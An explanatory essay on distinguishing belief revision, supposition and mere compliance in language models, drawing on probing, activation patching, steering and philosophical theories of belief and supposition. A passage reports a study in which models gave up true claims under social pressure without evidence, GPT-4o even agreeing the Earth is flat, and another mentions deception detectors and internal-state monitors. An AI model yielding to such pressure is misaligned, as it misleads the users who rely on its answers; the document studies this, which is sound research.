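# Telling belief revision, conditional answering and compliance apart inside language models

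## One changed answer and three explanations

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer many factual questions from that training alone. People also ask it about documents they provide, and sometimes a document contradicts what the model learned. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised this situation. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its training, with nothing relevant in the prompt. Contextual knowledge is what a passage in the prompt supplies. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two contradict each other.

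Suppose a model answers "Paris" when a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is. The user then adds a passage to the prompt, written like a page from a travel guide, that places the tower in Rome. When the user repeats the question, the model answers "Rome".

Researchers can produce such cases in bulk. Longpre and colleagues start with a question and a passage that answers it, then replace the answer with another name throughout the passage. In one altered text about the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. This replacement makes the passage false, but a correct passage can also conflict with what a model learned. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists information that was updated after a model's training as a common cause of conflict. In the Eiffel Tower case, what the model learned is correct and the passage is wrong.

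The case also depends on the model having known the answer beforehand. A single "Paris" could be a lucky guess, and if the model had no answer of its own, "Rome" would supply a missing answer rather than replace an existing one. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) check for prior knowledge by sampling 32 answers to each question with no passage present. They call a fact "highly known" only if at least 85 percent of the answers are right.

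### Three things that may have happened

The model may have revised its belief, meaning that it changed what it treats as actually true. Such a change carries over to questions outside the passage or conversation that caused it. For example, a woman who believes her neighbour when he says the corner bakery has moved across town will head there the next time she wants bread, and she will stop using the bakery as a landmark when she gives visitors directions. Similarly, a model that had revised its belief about the tower should leave it off a list of sights in Paris, even if the request has nothing to do with the travel guide.

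The model may instead be answering within a supposition. Supposition means taking a claim as given for the sake of a question or story while leaving one's view of the actual world unchanged. For example, someone in a family planning a trip to an island asks how they would get there if the ferry weren't running. The father replies that they would take the bridge at the north end and should leave an hour earlier, but he still thinks the ferry is running. Conditional answering means giving the answer that would hold if the supposition were true, and the supposition's frame is the stretch of context in which it is in force. On this account, the travel guide sets up a frame, as the opening page of a novel does. "Rome" is the right answer inside that frame, and the model can reason onward from it, for instance to the tower's distance from the Vatican.

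Or the model may only be complying, which means producing the output the context calls for without treating it as true, either of the actual world or within a frame it reasons from. Suppose a typist is copying out a letter that sets a meeting for 31 June. She knows that June has thirty days, but she types the date as it stands and draws no conclusions from it. Similarly, a question that follows a passage looks like a reading exercise, so the model may answer "Rome" only because that is the city in the passage.

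### Why the answer cannot decide between them

All three explanations predict the answer "Rome", so that answer favours none of them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the general problem in terms of propositional attitudes, the different stances, such as belief, desire and supposition, that one can take towards the same claim. We can know that a system represents the claim "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" without knowing which stance it takes towards that claim. This problem is separate from the dispute over what would make any state of a model a belief.

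Follow-up questions often don't settle which explanation is right. If the user asks whether the tower is really in Rome and the model says yes, it may have revised its belief. It could also still be answering within the supposition, as a character in the novel would, or complying with a context that still seems to call for agreement. If the user asks which river runs nearest the tower and the model names the Tiber, which the passage never mentions, bare copying becomes less likely, but revision and supposition explain the answer equally well. If the user tells the model to set the passage aside and it goes back to "Paris", it seems to have stopped supposing or complying, but the new instruction could also have caused a second revision. A pattern across many well-chosen questions can narrow the choice, though prompts seldom mark clearly where a supposition ends.

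The difference matters for lie detection. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that telling deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about what the model believes. If the passage changed the model's belief, "Rome" is an honest mistake. Monitors that read internal states face the same difficulty, and Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that finding a conversation on the "factual" side of a model's representations does not guarantee reliability. The difference also matters for retrieval systems, which fetch documents and have a model answer from them. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) give the example of a search engine that repeated a forum joke about putting glue in pizza sauce in May 2024. In their view, the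 model knew better but its answer gave no sign of it.

### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Researchers therefore examine the computation that leads to the answer. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers for non-specialists. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which refines them. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

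At each token position, the transformer carries one such vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. It holds the running state of the computation at that position. Each layer changes it in two steps. Several attention heads, working in parallel, bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms that information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates these steps with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a single MLP unit responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

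Each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the end of the prompt into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses these probabilities to pick the next token. For a longer answer, it appends that token to the text and runs the whole network again. In the Eiffel Tower case, the vector at the end of the question has to favour "Rome" over "Paris" by the last layer. Attention heads can carry "Rome" forward from the passage, while the network's training can supply "Paris".

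Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. The weights stay fixed while the model reads a prompt; only the activations change. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction in *From Weights to Activations* to classify ways of adapting a model, separating fine-tuning, which modifies the weights through further training, from prompting, which modifies only the input. The travel guide therefore cannot have erased anything from the model's parametric knowledge. Without the guide in the prompt, the model can answer "Paris" again on the next run.

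Chalmers separates lasting attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from attitudes that are currently active. In a neural network, he places the lasting attitudes in the weights and the active ones in the activations. A prompt can change only the active ones, so a revision caused by a passage lasts only as long as the passage stays in the context, and "carrying over" has to mean carrying over to other questions in that same context. By contrast, Chalmers discusses an edit to the weights that makes a model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, without any passage in the context.

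### Reading a state: truth probes

If a model keeps track of what is true, its activations should contain some trace of this. A truth probe is a simple classifier that looks for that trace. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train theirs in a typical way. They collect statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false sentences of the same form. For each statement, they record the model's residual stream at the final token, a full stop, because attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence by then. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gives them a vector of 4,096 numbers per statement at each of the 32 layers.

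For each layer they subtract the average vector of the training set and fit a logistic regression to the remainders. If h is the centred vector for a statement, the probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements tend to get high values and false ones low values. The vector w is then the truth direction at that layer. The further a statement's activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Researchers supply the training labels, and the model itself does not change.

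The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it as the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2, and three false ones score 0.4, −1.0 and −1.5. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe that put every statement on the "true" side of its threshold could still reach 1 if every true statement scored higher than every false one.

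An AUROC below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls inversion. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe at 0.1 is as informative as one at 0.9 but ranks the statements in the opposite direction. A probe at 0.5 provides no such ranking information, though a different probe might.

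Suppose that, after the travel guide, a probe scores "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" above "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and that the same reversal occurs for many other facts with altered passages. The probe's AUROC, measured against real-world truth, falls below 0.5. Revised beliefs would produce this result, but so would a direction that tracks what is true within the current frame, or one that tracks the answer the prompt requires. The probe's training examples may not have distinguished among the three.

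### Changing a state: steering and patching

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether a state affects the answer, researchers make a causal intervention, which means they change an activation while the model is running and observe the effect on the output.

Steering does this by adding a vector to the residual stream. One common way to get the vector, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the activations for each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. The researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at some layer, and the remaining layers process the altered state. The weights stay fixed, so the effect stops when the researcher stops adding the vector. A researcher could use a truth direction as the steering vector to push the state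 towards "true" while the model reads the claim about Rome, then see whether its later answers change.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change in this context. Unlike steering, which can push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, patching inserts a state the model did reach on a different input.

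A patch tests only the difference between two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would locate where the model handles language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer requires two components together, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer and breaking one has no visible effect.

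For the travel guide, the natural pair of prompts is the question with the passage and the same question without it. Both prompts end in the same words, so a researcher can copy the model's internal state at the last token of the first into the last token of the second. If the model then answers "Rome" without the passage, the copied state was enough to carry the passage's effect on the answer. That state might have encoded a changed belief about the tower, a supposition the model was still applying, or little more than the word the exercise called for.

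## What would make an internal state a belief, and a change in it a revision

To decide between these readings, we need an account of belief that can apply to a vector of numbers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two families of philosophical theory about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists look for the internal states that carry a belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its connection with behaviour. In the Eiffel Tower case, a dispositionalist would ask what the model answers, recommends and chooses across many situations after reading the travel guide. A representationalist would also want to find the internal state responsible for that behaviour.

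Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model, partly because the bets used to measure people's beliefs may not work on it. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one would win them a dollar. A language model can't collect the dollar and may have no use for it. But researchers can read and alter every activation in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what a representation would have to do for it to be useful to call it a belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

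### Four criteria for a belief-like state

A representation is accurate if a probe that reads it gives mostly correct verdicts on matters the model ought to know. Accuracy matters because beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and mostly false ones could hardly do that. The test has to use settled facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", rather than contested claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But on settled facts, truth correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, so a probe that had learned one of those properties instead would score just as well.

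Herrmann and Levinstein had already found a case of this kind. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that were good at telling true statements from false ones, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

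Those probes looked accurate but failed on coherence, which requires a probe's scores to be consistent with one another. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France", the scores add up to 1.7 instead of 1, so the probe isn't measuring a degree of belief. Rephrasing a statement shouldn't change its score, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probe should also work on combinations, such as two facts joined by "and". Researchers can test all this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

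A representation can also be coherent without being accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true at world *w*", where *w* is some possible world other than ours, is a coherent property. The facts in a well-made novel, for example, are as consistent with one another as real ones. A probe that tracked what is true inside the travel guide would score "The tower is in Rome" and "The tower is in Italy" high and "The tower is in Paris" low. Those scores would be coherent whether the model had revised its belief or was only supposing the guide to be true, so we can't use coherence to distinguish the two.

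Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects. A probe might separate true from false claims about the sizes of numbers, and handle their negations and combinations correctly, yet score claims about cities at random. It would be accurate and coherent about numbers but would not show what the model believes about anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for the interpreter's sake, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no single probe can read. They also cite some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

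The criterion of use requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. A researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the altered state was affecting its advice in the way a belief would. If it still recommends the umbrella however hard the researcher pushes, the probe may have found an accurate, coherent and uniform record of the facts that plays no part in the answer.

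Testing how a representation is used is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". A belief's effects also depend on the believer's aims, since an honest adviser and a liar can use the same true belief for opposite purposes. Supposition makes the test harder still, because people also reason from what they suppose, as the father did when he recommended the bridge. A test of use can therefore show belief only if it looks at decisions that the supposition doesn't cover.

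### Truth as the standard of belief

A state can carry information, and even represent the world, without being a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow has no knowledge of it. On their view, a belief is a representation whose standard of correctness is truth, which distinguishes believing from imagining. I can imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if I falsely believe it, my belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen.

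Many language models may have no beliefs. Developers first train a model to predict text, and at that stage its internal states only need to improve the predictions. If a simplified and false picture of the world predicted the training text best, there would be nothing wrong with a text predictor using it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this pre-training generally lack beliefs.

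Further training can change the standard. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully, so truth can become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed, or training text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. They acknowledge the difficulty that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may differ from what is true.

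The standard of truth separates belief from supposition in the travel guide example. "Rome" is a mistake if the model has revised its belief, even if the guide makes the mistake excusable, but it is not a mistake if the model is only supposing. The difference depends on what training shaped the state to do, and no probe can read that from a single activation.

The aim at truth explains why coherence should matter for a model at all. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a faithful imitation of it would too. Hofweber and colleagues derive the demand for coherence from the aim at truth, using a 1998 result by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives both a claim and its negation a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6. The ideal credences are 1 for whichever is true and 0 for the other, so the sum of the squared errors is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either case. Credences of 0.5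 and 0.5 would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the incoherent pair is further from the truth whether the claim is true or false.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure credence from a model's outputs. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and do the same for dissent:

credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model gives the forms of "yes" a total probability of 0.6 and the forms of "no" 0.2, with evasive replies taking up the rest, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They call this revealed belief and accept that the method won't work for a model that lies. It won't settle the Eiffel Tower case either, since a model could assent to "Rome" through belief revision, conditional answering or compliance.

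### Does one degree of belief predict many decisions?

A single question can't show whether a model's answer reflects a belief, but a large set of different questions might. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number per case is enough to predict what a model will say and choose about that case. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's data whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

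Smolin and Wilder asked each model for 16 separate outputs for every case, with 500 cases per domain. The outputs were one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-step scale and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three, and a consistent agent should give the same answer to all three in a group. For example, a model might have to decide whether to act if the rule is to act above a 20 percent probability, whether to accept a bet that wins four points or loses one, and whether to act if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. All three have a threshold of 20 percent, so a model that puts the chance at 25 percent should say yes to each. If the bet wins only two points, its threshold rises to 33 percent and the same model should decline.

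Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs. For each yes-or-no decision,

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*), with *β* > 0,

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and *α* and *β* set where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. The restriction on *β* makes the equation say something: a higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely. They inferred *z* for new cases from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

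For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variance. Weaker models did much worse. They also reacted to wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was framed as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined.

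A dispositionalist could reasonably take this as evidence of belief in the strongest models. It shows that their decisions and probability reports about a case depend on something in common, as one would expect of a belief in use. It doesn't locate an internal state, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. The test also wouldn't separate belief from supposition. If someone asks us to suppose that a certain player is the werewolf, our vote, odds and stated probability will be consistent with each other too.

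In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether such a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single run of it. They had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek 3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case without committing to a number. They then sampled several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variance in the estimates for a given case was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning. Text in the context shifted the apparent degree of belief while the weights stayed the same, even though the model had written that text itself and had received no new facts.

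### How firmly do models hold what they assert?

Some human beliefs barely change under pressure, because so much else depends on them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for similar beliefs in language models. They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, holding five fresh conversations on each proposition with each model.

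In each conversation the user asserted the opposite of the proposition, the model objected, and the user then pressed it without offering any evidence about the proposition. The user might appeal to friendship or trust, argue that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, use the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticise its style of arguing. Sokol and colleagues counted it as a capitulation when the model either endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

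The researchers found a way to make every model capitulate. The 2025 models typically gave in after three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship with the user worked on all eight. Some of the 2026 models resisted those appeals but gave in to arguments about whether a model can know anything. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, then claimed that the horizon is an edge and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp.

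These results don't establish that the models believed nothing very firmly. A single capitulation in five runs counted against a model, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often capitulation occurred. They also give conflicting descriptions of whether a conversation stopped at the first capitulation or continued for all 20 planned turns, so it's hard to tell how long the changes lasted. Their prompts discouraged hypothetical agreement, and they excluded answers that the model marked as hypothetical, but they accept that unmarked pretence or accommodation could explain what they saw. GPT-4o's lamp-like sun is the kind of detail a storyteller would add. The experiment shows that a model can reverse an assertion without evidence against it, which makes the reversal a poor example of a revised belief.

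### Revision when the weights stay fixed

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their criteria for beliefs held at a single moment and left open how beliefs should change. They do allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within one context, and suggest that some beliefs should stay stable as new information comes in. Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, whereas people get evidence by looking at the world or hearing from others. When engineers edit a model's weights to correct a fact, the change comes from outside the model and is not a response to reasons.

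A passage in the prompt is a better candidate for evidence than an edit, because the model has to connect the passage to the answer through its own computation. To count as evidence for a claim, a passage only has to be of a kind that people are more likely to produce when the claim is true. Travel guides normally meet this condition for claims about where famous towers are, but novels meet it much less well.

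For a model with fixed weights, revision can mean that a passage changes the activations that represent whether the model takes a claim to be true, and that the change meets three conditions. It has to affect the model's answers to questions that go beyond the passage, within the same context. It has to depend on evidence, so that a credible correction has more effect than fiction or an unrelated paragraph. And the model has to act on the changed state. Suppose that after a travel guide that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the user writes, "I'm in Paris until Sunday and want to see the Eiffel Tower; book whatever I need." A model that had revised its belief would look for a ticket to Rome.

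The evidence condition applies to a pattern of changes, since people who change their minds for bad reasons have still changed them. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this pattern in two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo reported an average confidence of 0.85 with no evidence. A correct supporting text raised this to 0.94. A text that contradicted the right answer lowered it only from 0.85 to 0.83, while a text from an unrelated question lowered it to 0.71. Irrelevant text should not change confidence, but here it had a larger effect than contradiction. At least in models like these, a shift in confidence after a passage is therefore weak evidence of revision until researchers have compared it with the shift after an unrelated passage.

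Accuracy is also the wrong standard for the model's belief about the claim in the passage. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training data and prompts, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test. They recognise that whoever controls the prompt can mislead a model into terrible beliefs. A false travel guide misleads in this way, and a model that revised its belief in response would hold a false belief, though perhaps a reasonable one.

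Smith and colleagues consider a harder case, a test in which researchers tell Gemini, Google's model, that it is Qwen, Alibaba's model, and count its later claims to be Qwen as lies. The test assumes that Gemini still believes it is Gemini. Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to get the model to drop the role, and concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about itself. By the definition given here, persistence alone doesn't show that, since a model that was only playing a role could also persist. But a model has few other clues to its own identity, and a statement from whoever set it up is fairly good evidence. The evidence for a changed belief would be much stronger if the new identity also affected decisions unrelated to playing Qwen.

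### The objection that every answer is conditional

This definition assumes that a model had a view to begin with. One can argue that no language model ever does:

1. A language model with fixed weights is a fixed function. It takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token.
2. Every answer comes from applying this function to some context. Even a bare question has its own wording, and usually hidden instructions and formatting around it.
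3. So an answer only shows what the model outputs given a certain context.
4. A belief about the actual world would be a view that the model holds outright, whatever the context.
5. To revise a belief is to give up one outright view for another.
6. The model has no outright views, so it has nothing to revise.

If *f* is the function, *q* the question about the tower and *g* the travel guide, then *f*(*q*) = Paris and *f*(*g*, *q*) = Rome. Both equations were true before the user typed anything, and both are still true afterwards. On this argument, the user has only given the function a different input, so the model hasn't revised a belief.

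In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) build a theory of what these systems are from the same starting point. A chatbot built on a pre-trained model begins with a text that sets a scene, usually a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. The model continues the text in a way that its training data makes likely, and so produces lines for a character who fits the description. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor because it has no part fixed in advance. Many characters are compatible with the conversation at any point, and each new line rules some of them out.

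They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not picked one beforehand. In their view, there is also no true character behind the roles a chatbot plays.

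The theory can still describe ordinary mistakes. Suppose developers froze a model's weights before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, and the model gives France as the champions. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model literally believes this. They say it is playing a well-informed, truthful character from the standpoint of 2018, who does believe it. By the same reasoning, after the travel guide the model is playing someone who has read that the tower is in Rome, and if anything has changed its mind, it is that character.

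### What the objection leaves standing

People don't meet the demand for outright views either. Before the woman heard about the bakery, it was already true that she would walk to the old shop if nobody spoke to her, and across town if her neighbour told her it had moved. Both facts were still true after the conversation, but we would still say that she had a belief about the bakery and that it changed. Her belief was the state she was in, and hearing the news altered that state. In a model, the corresponding state is in the activations, which the guide alters.

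The argument also confuses two senses of "conditional". When the father says how the family would travel if the ferry weren't running, his answer is about an imagined day. If he had just heard on the radio that the ferry had stopped, he might give the same directions, but they would be about today, even though the radio report caused them. Every output of a model depends on context in the way his second answer depends on the report, but it doesn't follow that every output is about a supposed world.

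Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that being trained to predict the next token doesn't rule out a model having beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict, and whether it does is an empirical question.

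A defender of the role-play theory can accept this but reply that the state belongs to the character. Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to models without fine-tuning. They thought it "unclear" how far it would hold for fine-tuned models, since the line between the simulator and its characters might break down. Developers now train models towards one assistant character that appears by default in most conversations. If part of that training rewarded truthfulness, any beliefs in Hofweber and colleagues' sense would most naturally belong to this character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report some support for such a stable background. They found that prompts to play historical figures barely moved truth-probe scores, while some deeper forms of training did move them. One can still call the default character a role, but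 a role that persists across most conversations and is responsive to the truth can supply the earlier beliefs that revision requires.

Shanahan also expects that various extensions of large language models could gradually make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to them more literally, though he urges caution for now on his page *Large Language Models*.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs. These quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not the abstract model. This view allows for revision, since a conversation can contain "Paris" at one point and "Rome" later. But researchers usually compare a run that contains the passage with a separate run that doesn't. If each conversation has its own believer, the two runs involve two believers that read different things, and neither revised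 a belief. To observe a revision on this view, researchers would have to record the state before and after the passage within a single conversation.

The objection also makes no distinction between kinds of dependence on context. The travel guide is relevant to where the tower stands and how to get there, but not to the boiling point of water or the capital of Peru. If a model answers those last two questions the same way after a guide, a recipe and a legal contract, calling the answers conditional tells us very little about them. Such stable answers give us a baseline for detecting a change. How stable they are in a given model is an empirical question, and the drop in GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence after unrelated text shows that irrelevant context can have an effect.

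Relevance alone isn't enough, however. A novel that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is as relevant to a question about the tower as a travel guide that puts it there. But only the guide gives a reader some reason to believe the tower is in Rome, since the novel's reader is just meant to imagine it. A model that revises beliefs has to respond to that difference, even when the two texts contain the same sentence.

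## Supposing something compared with coming to believe it

Someone reading a novel that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome can use what she knows about Rome to work out that, in the story, the tower is a short trip from the Vatican. A tourist who believed a travel guide that put the tower in Rome would reason the same way. Philosophers have several theories of how supposing resembles believing, and some are precise enough to calculate with.

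### The Ramsey test

In a footnote published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey imagined two people arguing over whether q will happen if p does, when neither knows whether p is true. He thought they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis. Later philosophers turned this remark into the Ramsey test, in which you decide whether to accept "if p, then q" by temporarily adding p to your beliefs and checking whether you now accept q.

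The two people in Ramsey's example had no view about p. Someone who already believes that p is false can't simply add p, because their beliefs would then be inconsistent. Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, quotes a 1968 version by Robert Stalnaker that handles this case. After adding p, you adjust your other beliefs until they are consistent again, keeping p, and only then consider q. When the father supposes that the ferry isn't running, he sets aside his belief that it leaves at nine. He can keep his beliefs about the bridge, and he uses them to answer.

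Swanson describes a standard analysis of supposition, on which to suppose p is to add p temporarily to what you accept and reason as you would if you believed it. This makes supposing a revision that you intend to undo. But the analysis doesn't settle which other beliefs to adjust. Someone who supposes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome must set aside her belief that it is in Paris, but it is less clear what she should do with her belief that thousands of photographs show it beside the Seine.

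### Indicative and subjunctive supposition

Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish two ways of supposing, which English usually marks by the mood of the verb. Their example is President Kennedy's assassination. If someone says, "Suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy", we conclude that somebody else did, because we are still sure that Kennedy was shot. If someone says, "Suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy", we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, indicative supposition, we consider what we would think if we learned that the claim was true, while in the second, subjunctive supposition, we consider how things would have gone if something had made it true.

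For indicative supposition, the standard rule for probabilities is conditionalisation:

c(X | S) = c(X and S) / c(S),

where c(X) is a person's credence in X and S is what she supposes. The rule discards every possibility in which S is false and scales up the rest in proportion. For subjunctive supposition, Eva and colleagues use imaging, a rule that David Lewis proposed in 1976. Under imaging, each possibility in which S is false hands its entire credence to the most similar possibility in which S is true.

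Suppose a historian gives a credence of 0.98 to Oswald having shot Kennedy, 0.019 to someone else having done it, and 0.001 to nobody having shot him. Conditionalising on Oswald not having shot Kennedy leaves only the last two possibilities, so her credence in another gunman becomes 0.019/0.020 = 0.95. Imaging instead moves the whole 0.98 to "nobody shot him", because a world in which Oswald fired and missed is more like ours than a world with a second gunman. Her credence that nobody shot him becomes 0.981, and her credence in another gunman stays at 0.019.

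The same contrast appears in theories that use no numbers and cover only what a person believes outright. AGM revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, corresponds to indicative supposition. Update, which Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon described in 1992, corresponds to subjunctive supposition. Both make the smallest change needed to include the new claim, but they measure the size of a change differently. AGM revision moves to the set of beliefs closest to the old set as a whole. Katsuno–Mendelzon update takes each situation that the old beliefs allow, changes it just enough to make the new claim true, and collects the results.

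For example, a woman knows that exactly one of two lamps in the next room is on. If she learns that the desk lamp is on, she can infer that the ceiling lamp is off, as in AGM revision. If instead someone goes in and makes sure the desk lamp is on, she can't infer anything about the ceiling lamp, because it may have been the one already on. Eva and colleagues found conditions under which conditionalisation agrees with AGM revision and imaging agrees with Katsuno–Mendelzon update. They found no such conditions for conditionalisation and update, or for imaging and revision.

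Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, explain the difference between indicative and subjunctive supposition in terms of cause and effect. Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5 percent. The alarm sounds 98 percent of the time if there is a fire and 15 percent of the time if there isn't. If she supposes indicatively that the alarm is sounding, she treats it as something she has observed, and her credence in a fire rises to 3.2 percent. If she supposes it subjunctively, she treats the alarm as if someone had set it off by hand, and her credence in a fire stays at 0.5 percent. Either way, she expects an evacuation with 98 percent confidence. Both kinds of supposition change her view of the alarm's effects, but only the indicative kind changes her view of its causes.

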